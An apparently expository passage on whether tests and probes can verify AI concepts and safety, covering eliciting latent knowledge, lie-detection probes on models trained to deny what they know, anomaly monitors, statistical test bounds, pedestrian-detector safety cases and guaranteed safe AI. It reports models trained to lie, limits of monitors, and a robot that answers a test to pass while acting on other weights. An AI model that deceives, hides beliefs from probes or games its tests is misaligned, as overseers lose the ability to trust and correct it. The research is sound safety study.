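Another approach is to reward varied answers during training. The direct translator's answers vary more than the human simulator's, because the human simulator answers "yes" both when the diamond is safe and when a picture hides that it is gone. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes this approach and a counterexample. Suppose a person watching the video would put the chance of a hidden theft at 1%. A reporter could answer "no" in 1% of such cases, using irrelevant details of the predictor's state to choose which. Its answers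 would vary, but the "no" answers would be unrelated to actual thefts.

The usual objection is that this shows only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. But they also consider it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would just translate what the predictor has already computed, because this may be the most natural way to answer. Simulating a person also takes extra computation, which training might avoid.

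A small probe can't carry out a long simulation of human reasoning by itself, so it is reasonable to hope that it will read the truth from a system's activations rather than what a person would believe. This hope is weaker for a language model, which has learned to predict what people write. Its activations may already represent what a person would believe, and a probe could read that as easily as the truth.

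### Tests on models with known answers

Experiments can measure how often the hopeful outcome occurs, provided that the researchers know the right answers and don't use them to train the probe. Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, models prompted with "Bob" accept a sum as correct if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. They trained one model for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks, 96 in total.

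"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" studies models finetuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The paper trains probes on Alice's easy questions and tests whether they can identify the correct answers to Bob's hard ones. A probe that follows Bob's answers has an average AUROC of 0.53 on those hard questions, and a probe trained with the correct answers reaches 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, which closes 75% of the gap. Much of the information about the right answer is therefore still in the model's activations even when it gives Bob's wrong one.

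Probes in the middle layers usually still reported the correct answer when the name changed to Bob, but some probes in later layers followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe performs nearly as well on its own training distribution as it does at any other layer, which requires no examples with the name Bob.

This is the strongest evidence here that probes can recover the true answer when a model gives a false one, but the task is easier than the vault problem. Alice's training questions include some that Bob would get wrong, so they rule out a probe that always gives Bob's answers. In the vault problem, the human simulator gets every training example right, so the data can't rule it out. The models were also trained to give the true answer whenever they saw "Alice", whereas the vault's predictor was never trained to express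 its knowledge in human terms.

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center has since proposed a method that doesn't need a translation. It aims to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that it will only appear to stay. A detector learns what the model's internal activity looks like in trusted cases and raises an alarm if a new prediction comes about in an unusual way, without having to identify what has gone wrong.

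Mallen and colleagues tried a simple anomaly detector. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for new questions departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. With logistic-regression probes, the detector still scored between 0.78 and 0.85 on three tasks where the models barely behaved differently for the two names, so it may have reacted partly to the name itself. Such a detector could help people decide which predictions to investigate, but many harmless things are unusual too.

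Al Zami and colleagues also tested for hidden knowledge, using identical denials. With help from an AI assistant, they wrote 60 questions that the models could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after each question, so that it was a lie for the first group and honest for the second, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. The resulting "knowledge direction" separated the lies from the honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. But a classifier given only the text could tell the two groups of questions apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the questions' topics.

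The vault's predictor isn't trained to hide anything, and a model that is might be harder to read. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 such models at the UK's AI Security Institute. One of them has learned to assume that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

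The table compares lies a model was prompted to tell with lies it learned to tell in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
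| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions, without activations | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranks lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its classifications are close to chance. Much of its failure therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues also corrected the code that set the threshold in an earlier study, which had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. The corrected figure was 73.2%.

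In tests on 31 models of very different sizes, all the detectors tended to catch prompted lies better in more capable models. That trend is a reason for optimism, but nobody has shown that it holds for trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes may contribute to an audit that uses many kinds of evidence, but that we are still far from being able to make confident claims about what a model believes.

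Their best detector of the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was another language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning. This comparison somewhat favors the language model over the probes, because the researchers also used the written reasoning to decide which false answers were lies. They kept a false answer only if the reasoning clearly showed that the model believed otherwise, so the test would have left out any lie where the model kept its belief out of its reasoning. Any test of lie detectors has the same problem, because it can only include lies that somebody could already detect in another way.

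## What can tests establish about rare and new situations?

Developers who can't read a system's concept from its activations can still test its behavior. For example, they can run a pedestrian detector on situations where people know the right answer and count its mistakes. A detector that makes no mistakes in 10,000 situations may still have an error rate above zero, but developers can calculate the highest rate consistent with that result.

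### Three divided by the number of tests

Let $p$ be the probability that the detector is wrong about a situation drawn at random from a distribution $P$. It gets $n$ independent situations right with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system makes no mistakes in $n$ tests, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is $3/n$. This means that if the true error rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such sets of tests would end without a mistake. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%. To lower it to one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a mistake. A single mistake raises the limit to $4.7/n$.

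The tests must be independent, and camera images rarely are. At 30 images a second, someone who takes ten seconds to cross the road appears in 300 images, so three million images may contain only 10,000 people. If the detector recognises each person in all of their images or in none, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times weaker than if every image were an independent test.

The tests must also be relevant. In the earlier example of Detector A, road workers in reflective strips appeared in five of every 10,000 situations. To show that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these workers, a developer needs 3,000 tests that include them. A developer who relied on random driving would need six million situations to get that many.

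The labels also limit what a test can establish. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define the error rate as the probability that the network's answer differs from the true one, weighting each input by how often it occurs in use. They point out that training cannot remove all error when people label the same image differently. A developer who wants to demonstrate an error rate of one in a million also needs labels that are wrong less often than that. People can recheck every image where the detector and the label disagree, but this won't reveal images where both are wrong in the same way.

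Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing can't establish the failure rates required of life-critical flight software, which can be as low as one per billion hours. By the formula above, establishing that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one test rig. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do (1.09 per 100 million miles). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. Cruise's cars drove five million miles before a pedestrian was hurt. By the same formula, that record supported an upper limit of one injury per 1.7 million miles.

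### When use differs from the tests

The limit applies only to situations drawn from $P$. Suppose the system is used where situations follow another distribution, $Q$. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of situations:

$$\delta = \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)|.$$

The situations in which the detector is wrong form one such set. Its probability can therefore be at most $\delta$ higher under $Q$ than under $P$, and after $n$ tests without a mistake the 95% limit becomes

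$$\Pr_Q[\text{error}] \;\le\; \frac{3}{n} + \delta.$$

Take a detector that has passed three million tests, none with a worker in reflective strips. It moves to a district where one encounter in 200 is with such a worker and everything else is as before. Then $\delta$ is 0.005 and the limit is

$$0.000001 + 0.005 = 0.005001,$$

about 5,000 times the limit from the tests. Another 27 million tests of the old kind would reduce it by less than 0.000001. The limit isn't too pessimistic either, because a detector that misses every worker in strips would pass all the old tests and then fail in 0.5% of encounters.

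Usually nobody can measure $\delta$ as accurately as this requires. To show that new situations make up less than a millionth of encounters in the district, someone would have to observe about three million encounters there and find nothing new. The nested guarantee described earlier also needs data from the new environment. Experiments on how much blur or frost people tolerate don't need such data, but they cover only changes that someone has listed in advance.

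### Dividing the operating domain

If engineers know which situations are missing, they can test those directly. Divide the operating domain into classes, let $q_k$ be the share of encounters in class $k$, and let $p_k$ be the error rate within it. The overall error rate is then

$$\Pr_Q[\text{error}] = \sum_k q_k\,p_k.$$

Passing all of a thousand tests with workers in strips puts the error rate for that class below 0.003. That class then contributes at most $0.005 \times 0.003 = 0.000015$ to the error rate in the new district. Adding the limit for everything else gives 0.000016, or one error in 62,500 encounters. The old limit was one in 200, and millions of random tests couldn't have lowered it this far. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the total is at least 90%. If the system moves again, engineers can keep the class results and count only how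 often each class occurs, provided that the situations within each class stay the same.

It is difficult to know which classes to use. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derived a list of data requirements from an operating domain. Their imaginary car drives on British roads in daylight and variable weather, and must stop if a pedestrian is using a crossing. They then compared the list with JAAD, a public collection of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe.

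The collection had no British crossings, fog or sunsets, and nobody running, carrying an umbrella or wearing a waterproof jacket. It also left out people with disabilities and people of different skin colours. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres, the distance at which the car has to decide whether to stop. The images came from five locations, and the great majority of the videos came from one of them. A high score on this collection would have been little evidence of how well a network would perform in fog on British roads, and the list of requirements makes this clear before anyone trains one.

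Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector on the collection. They report its log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians it missed, averaged over settings that range from few false alarms to many.

| Height of pedestrian in the image (pixels) | Miss rate, fully visible | Miss rate, more than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 25.7% |
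| 200–400 | 7.5% | 19.1% |

The figure for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels was 29.0%, but the figures for the smallest and for those 200 to 400 pixels tall differed sixfold. The smallest matter most here because the car would have to make its decision while a pedestrian still appears about that small, which is when the detector performs worst. The car's images are 1,280 pixels wide, so if the camera's view were 50 degrees across, an adult 50 metres away would be about 48 pixels tall.

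Coverage measures how many of the listed situations the tests include, and engineers can reach full coverage with few tests. Forty yes-or-no features have too many combinations to test them all, but nine well-chosen scenes are enough to include every combination of values for every *pair* of features. Such a set is good at exposing failures that occur whenever two particular conditions are present together, such as darkness and a child. It gives almost no information about the system's error rate. Even if the nine scenes were a random sample, nine correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of 28%.

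Engineers testing ordinary software also measure how much of the program the tests run. The closest equivalent for a neural network is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. The analogy is poor because a neuron, unlike a line of code, usually has no meaning that someone gave it. Bensalem and colleagues report that such measures are only weakly related to defects, so raising coverage may not uncover more of them.

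### Searching simulations for failures

Engineers can use a simulator to search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen. They describe a scene with a set of numbers, such as the time of day, the density of fog, and the pedestrian's height and speed. They then score each run by, for instance, the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. A search program changes the numbers, keeps the changes that reduce this distance, and continues until it finds a collision or runs out of time.

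Engineers can generate fog or a near-crash whenever they want, without putting anyone in danger. They can also save the expensive track tests for the scenes that the search picks out. As with any generated scene, nobody has to label the images.

A collision found in this way shows that the simulated system can fail, and repeating the scene on a track can confirm that the real one does too. But the collision rate in the search isn't the rate on the road, because the search was designed to favor dangerous scenes. Engineers can correct for this if they know how much more often each scene appeared in the search than it does on the road. For example, if 100,000 runs produce 40 collisions and every collision scene was 1,000 times as common in the search, each collision counts as a thousandth, and the estimated rate on the road is $40/(1{,}000 \times 100{,}000)$, or four in ten million. However,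 nobody knows how often a scene such as a child wearing dark clothes in fog occurs on the road.

A search that finds no collisions establishes even less, since the program may not have tried the situations that cause them. The simulator also contains only what its designers put in. If none of its pedestrians can sit down, no search will find that the car runs over seated people. Bensalem and colleagues add that an image can look photographic to a person without being realistic for a network, so someone has to argue separately that results carry over from the simulator to the road.

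### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in use

No list of situations will be complete, so engineers often add a monitor that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the data. Bensalem and colleagues describe one that records the network's internal features for many known examples, groups similar ones, and draws a box around each group. The system accepts a decision if its features fall in a "positive" box, drawn around correct decisions, and rejects it if they fall in a "negative" box, drawn around mistakes. If an input falls outside all the boxes, the monitor has no recorded examples to judge it by.

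With enough examples in a box, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the error rate inside it. They can also estimate how often future inputs will fall inside the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the two into one guarantee. Both calculations assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so they don't cover an unfamiliar situation whose features fall in a positive box.

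There is also a mathematical limit on what any such monitor can do. Let $a$ be the share of familiar inputs that set off the alarm, and suppose that no input is more than $c$ times as common in the new situation as among the familiar ones. Adding up over all the inputs that set off the alarm gives

$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[\text{alarm}] \;\le\; c\,a.$$

In a car, $a$ has to be tiny. At 30 images a second, allowing one false alarm an hour means $a = 1/108{,}000$. Suppose that, in the features the monitor compares, a worker in reflective strips at night is indistinguishable from a roadside reflector post, and that posts appear in 1% of familiar images. Then $c$ is 100, and the monitor raises an alarm for at most one in 1,080 images of such workers. Engineers could choose features that separate workers from posts if they knew that workers were the problem. But they have to finalize the monitor before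 they know what the new situation will be, and for any choice of features, some new situations will look familiar.

A monitor may also raise an alarm about something unfamiliar that the detector handles correctly, such as a purple lorry. Monitors help most with large changes, such as a blocked lens or a type of road that the data never included, and they help only if the car can respond safely to the alarm.

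### Assembling a safety argument

None of these methods is enough alone, so engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument breaks a claim about the whole system into narrower claims until a test result, an analysis or a document can support each one.

Gauerhof and colleagues give the top level of such an argument. They turn "The car stops if a pedestrian is crossing" into a requirement that the detector identify everyone on or within a metre of the crossing from 50 metres away. They then derive two measurable limits from it. The detector may miss a person in at most one image out of five, and it must place people within 50 centimetres of their true position. Further requirements cover the training data, such as the types of crossing, the range of weather and the accuracy of the labels. The researchers found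 that the JAAD dataset failed many of these, and they could not check some other requirements, including the limit of one image in five.

The researchers at York in this group later turned the process into published guidance called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which sets out the claims and evidence needed at each stage from requirements to deployment. Among the international standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system performs too poorly or is incompletely specified, as when a detector has never learned to recognise a seated person. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Before it appeared, Bensalem and colleagues complained that the existing standards gave only high-level principles and left the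 concrete methods to interpretation.

Much of the argument still depends on judgement. Gauerhof and colleagues set five requirements for complete data, each for a "sufficient" range of something, such as weather, pedestrians, distances, partly hidden people or sensor faults, and they give no numbers for any of them. Writing the argument down lets other engineers see these judgements and challenge them. For example, the researchers assume that a car at 60 km/h loses 20 km/h every second and conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop. Its average speed while braking is only 30 km/h, so it stops in 25 metres. The mistake is on the safe side, because the extra distance gives the car a second and a half to decide, but it also determines which images the data must contain.

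To keep their example simple, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. Uber's software in Tempe was built on nearly the same assumption, and the car running it killed a woman who was crossing elsewhere. A safety case could satisfy every requirement on Gauerhof and colleagues' list and still not cover her situation.

### Short tests of an agent's values

People can get a driving licence after a test of less than an hour, without having to recognise three million pedestrians. A short test can be enough when the tester already knows a lot about how the candidate might be wrong. In general, a set of questions $S$ certifies a concept $c^*$ if every other concept the candidate could have would lead to a wrong answer on at least one question in $S$. The test can therefore be shorter when there are fewer alternatives to rule out.

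Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use this idea to design a "driver's test" for robots. A robot counts as exactly aligned if its behaviour is the best possible according to the human's reward function, which assigns a number to each state. They assume that this function is a weighted sum of features,

$$R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s),$$

where the list $\phi(s)$ describes the state and the weights $w$ express how much each item matters. They also assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks an action that is best according to some weights $w'$ of its own, and that it uses the same features as the human.

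Let $\Phi_a$ be the total of each feature that the robot can expect in the future if it takes action $a$ and then behaves as the human would want, with later totals counting for less. The robot is aligned if, in every state,

$$w'\cdot(\Phi_a - \Phi_b) > 0$$

for each action $a$ that is best by the human's standards and each action $b$ that isn't. Many of these conditions follow from others, and the test needs to include only those that don't.

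A delivery robot, for example, has two features, packages delivered and people endangered, which the human weights at 1 and $-10$. The robot's environment contains hundreds of shortcuts, each of which endangers one person and gains between one and five packages. Two questions are enough to check whether the robot would refuse them all. The first is whether it would rather deliver a package than not, and the second is whether it would refuse to endanger someone for five packages. If it answers yes to both, its weight on packages is positive and its weight on people endangered is below $-5$ times its weight on packages, so it will also refuse the shortcuts that gain fewer packages.

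Brown and colleagues prove that efficient exact tests exist if the tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards in particular states, the values it assigns to states and actions, or its preferences between courses of action. Watching the robot act is not enough, because a robot whose weights are all zero values every action equally and might take the right one throughout the test and a different one afterwards. For robots that reveal only their actions, Brown and colleagues study heuristic tests, which lack the same guarantee.

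What these tests establish depends mostly on their assumptions. A robot with weights of 1 and $-6$ passes the two questions, but it would endanger someone for eight packages if it moved to a place where that was possible. Brown and colleagues address this problem in theory. If testers can build the test environments themselves, they can verify alignment across infinitely many others by watching the robot's policy in just two. The theory doesn't cover a robot that gives whatever answers will pass the test but acts on other weights.

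For concepts, the test's decisive assumption is that the human and the robot share the same features. Brown and colleagues allow these features to be complicated and learned, so "people endangered" could be the output of a neural network. If the robot's version of this feature doesn't count someone sitting in the road, the robot can have perfect weights, answer the test correctly, and still drive into them. The test checks how much weight the robot gives to whatever it counts as a person, so another method is needed to check whether it counts the right things.

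### Tests made for people

A short test of the concept itself would work only if the ways a system can misunderstand it were similarly restricted. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams for people rely on such a restriction. A student who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two exposes the mistake.

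Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. Let $F_h$ be the set of ways people interpret a concept, including the correct one, and let $F_l$ be the same for language models. A keystone for people is also valid for models if $F_l = F_h$, though $F_l \subseteq F_h$ is enough. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

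They tested how common it is using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The paper doubles the classification error rates so that 1 corresponds to guessing, but the table gives the original rates.

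| Model | Wrong classifications | Wrong new examples | Wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In a second experiment, models produced an example or non-example of a concept and later classified it as one or the other. Their answers conflicted in 11% of cases on average, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from inconsistent use of a concept rather than consistent use of a mistaken one. This makes short tests less reliable, because a system that applies a concept inconsistently can pass a question once and fail it the next time.

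The claim about people is the weak point. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The critic doubts that human error rates would be as high as 20–30%, but accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly. The post halves all three columns of the original table, although according to the table's caption only the classification rates were doubled. In one of the paper's own examples, a model correctly works out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and then marks its own answer wrong. This example supports the objection, because plenty of people who can define "second cousin" would hesitate over that question.

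Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stronger keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. It predicted further success only slightly better than the definition alone. But their criterion for success was strict. A model had to get ten more questions right in a row, and one that gets 95% of questions right would do this only 60% of the time.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the rates shouldn't be read as current, but the logical point doesn't depend on them. Inferring from an exam result that a model has a concept requires an assumption about how models go wrong, and few test developers collect the data to check it. The review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recorded whether 451 language-model benchmarks compared models with people, and only 146 did. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with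 Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites work that made such a comparison and found that models' answers to personality questionnaires didn't vary together the way people's do, so the same score may not measure the same trait in both.

### Sampling the requirements

If nobody can restrict the possible misunderstandings, the alternative is to return to random sampling, but of something broader than situations. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes sampling requirements. Each requirement has a way of scoring mistakes from 0 to 1, a distribution of situations, and a threshold for the average score. For a car, one requirement might cover ordinary lane-keeping and another avoiding sudden hazards. A rare hazard can then get as much weight as everyday driving, and good lane-keeping can't make up for hitting someone.

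The test is simple. Fix the system, draw $n$ requirements at random, try the system on $k$ fresh situations for each, and accept it only if its average score meets every threshold. Suppose that we want 95% confidence that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all requirements are violated by more than a margin $\gamma$. It is enough to take

$$n = \frac{2\ln 20}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{6}{\varepsilon}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}.$$

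The constant is 6, twice the 3 in the basic bound, because $k$ situations are just enough to catch a badly violated requirement at least half the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the test needs 600 requirements and 35 situations for each, or 21,000 situations in total. The result holds for systems of any size and requires no assumptions about rationality or human-like mistakes.

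But a margin of 0.1 is far too large for safety. A detector that should miss nobody could miss 10% of pedestrians without counting as a violation. With a margin of 0.001, the formula requires about 350,000 situations for each requirement and 208 million altogether. When a requirement allows no mistakes, a direct calculation shows that far fewer are needed. Testing 693 situations gives a 50% chance of revealing an error rate of 0.001, which brings the total down to about 416,000.

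The developers also can't rely on the test result once they have used it to fix failures in the system. They then need a fresh sample of requirements or an analysis that accounts for the repeated attempts.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that their guarantee is relative to the distribution from which the requirements are drawn, and they warn that a set with many near-duplicates can leave important aspects of a task uncovered. Suppose that 0.2% of the requirements concern people sitting or lying in the road, and that the system fails them all. A sample of 600 contains none of these with probability $0.998^{600}$, or 30%, so the system has a good chance of passing. The certificate that it fails less than 1% of the requirements would still be true. If someone had written five versions of each requirement about people in the road, these would make up about 1% of the total, and the chance of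 missing them all would fall to about 0.2%. The strength of the evidence about people in the road therefore depends on how many versions of those requirements someone happened to write.

Writing thousands of requirements by hand is slow, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate them and look for gaps by studying where candidate systems fail. They warn that the generator and the system under test could share blind spots. If both learned from data with no wheelchair users, the requirements might not mention wheelchair users, and the system could meet every threshold without having to recognise one.

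## Can a guarantee rest on a concept such as harm?

No instrument can measure harm the way a tape measure can measure a car's position in its lane. Whether an action harms someone depends on what happens afterwards, what would have happened otherwise, and how people value the difference. A surgeon who amputates an infected leg leaves the patient worse off than he was before the infection but better off than he would have been without the operation. People who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about which comparison matters.

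Anyone who wants to prove that a system does no harm has to get the definition of harm from people, either by inferring it from what they choose and avoid or by writing it down.

### Inferring values from behaviour

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) examines inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person wants from how they act. Standard methods assume that the person knows how the world works. If the person doesn't, the program can mistake their ignorance for a preference.

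In their example, Alice wants a coffee and would much rather get it from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way into the courtyard is through an unlocked building. Alice thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows it is unlocked concludes that she likes the restaurant better.

Some made-up numbers show how confident this observer can become. Suppose we watch Alice in three towns. In the first, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. In the other two it is in a courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when both places seem reachable, and that she goes to the restaurant whenever only the restaurant does. Let $R$ be her preference, $\tilde T$ her beliefs about how the town works, and $\zeta$ the choices we saw. Bayes' rule gives

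$$P(R,\tilde T \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(\zeta \mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

| Alice prefers | She knows the buildings are open | Probability of the choices we saw |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method uses only the top two rows and assigns a 90% probability to Alice preferring the restaurant. Using all four rows and equal prior probabilities gives an 83% probability that she prefers the bakery. More data of the same kind makes the standard method worse. After three more towns with the same pattern, it assigns almost 99% probability to the wrong answer.

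Rane and colleagues found this failure in simulated mazes, where some travellers didn't notice that they could walk through certain squares. The standard method was confidently wrong about a traveller who preferred one goal but could see a way to it in only one maze out of three. A method that inferred beliefs and preferences together got it right.

They then showed 100 people replays of the same routes and asked what each traveller preferred. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% answered correctly, compared with 70% in the difficult one. People's answers correlated more closely with the joint method (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), though each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that some travellers overlook the openings, so the experiment shows that people can use this information, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

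The paper also gives a formula that limits how much the wrong assumption can cost:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1 .$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count, and the last factor measures how far the person's beliefs about the next state differ from reality, on a scale from 0 to 2. It is 2 for someone who mistakes an open door for a wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is then $180R_{\max}$, but no two ways of acting can differ by more than $20R_{\max}$. For a mistake like Alice's, the formula therefore excludes no possible outcome, and the simulations are better evidence.

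A system that learned about harm from people's choices could go wrong in the same way. Rane and colleagues mention a teenager who vapes without realising that it is as risky as smoking. A system that assumed the teenager knew the risk would conclude that he didn't mind damaging his lungs.

Inferring beliefs as well as preferences helps only when the data can separate them. If we had seen Alice only in the two courtyard towns, the joint method would put the bakery at 36%, and nothing in her behaviour could separate her beliefs from her preferences. Rane and colleagues also supplied the possible beliefs by hand, and acknowledge that real situations have countless features that someone might misunderstand. Even with perfect inference, people would still have to decide whether the rule should follow what someone wants now or what they would want if they knew more.

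### Writing the definition down

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of systems with three parts. A world model $W$ describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification $\phi$ states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves either that the system satisfies $\phi$ in $W$ or that the probability of it failing to do so is at most $\varepsilon$. They want public deliberation to decide how much risk $\phi$ allows, and they want $W$ to cover every future effect that bears on $\phi$.

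If a robot hands out medicines on a hospital ward, its world model has to include patients' allergies, or no proof about allergic reactions is possible. The robot also has to recognise which patient is in which bed, because a correct model that starts from the wrong state gives wrong predictions. The specification $\phi$ has to state whether drowsiness counts as harm. People can trust the verifier because it doesn't have to recognise anything, but it also can't detect omissions from $\phi$.

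Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the model's predictions and what really happens. Then

$$\Pr_{\text{world}}[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \varepsilon + \delta + \Pr_{\text{world}}[\text{harm, but } \phi \text{ is satisfied}].$$

Suppose the verifier proves that $\varepsilon$ is one in a million per dose and the model is perfect. If $\phi$ doesn't mention drowsiness, and one dose in 10,000 makes a patient drowsy enough to fall, the real risk is about 100 times the certified figure. A better verifier can lower $\varepsilon$, but it can't reduce the risk of these falls.

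Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as an example of a specification, that a system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Formal definitions of harm and causation would make this precise. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for both but don't claim that either is easy to define. They also suggest defining harm separately for each context, or using several specifications at once, perhaps learned from data. A learned specification is another reference model, so someone has to validate it against people's judgements.

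They compare their aim with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers can measure loads, and everyone agrees on whether a bridge has collapsed.

### Objections and replies

Neither side of the dispute expects to prove much about a large model's weights. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a published reply to him and other critics, largely agrees. Defenders of the approach want to check the AI's proposals instead. The AI can compute a proposal in any way, but it has to supply a proof with each one, and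 a simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before the proposal takes effect.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer engineers to spend that time studying particular threats. Andrew Dickson, another critic whom the reply quotes, gives the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed but not that the lander would reach the ground safely.

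According to the reply, a model can be vague as long as it is true. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a valid proof without predicting the temperature. Sensors can then compare the world with the model, and a backup system can take over if the two don't match. This monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. A critic commenting on the reply therefore goes too far in saying that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. However, the monitor can check only what its sensors measure, such as whether the temperature has passed 50 degrees, and no sensor can show that a specification has overlooked a kind of harm.

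Dickson also doubts that guarantees can hold for more than short periods. Defenders accept that this may be true, and describe a design that depends less on long-term guarantees. At each step, the gatekeeper checks only that a simpler backup controller could still rescue the system a couple of steps later. This could work well for a power grid, but it would do little about harms that nobody can undo, such as a false medical claim that thousands of people have already read.

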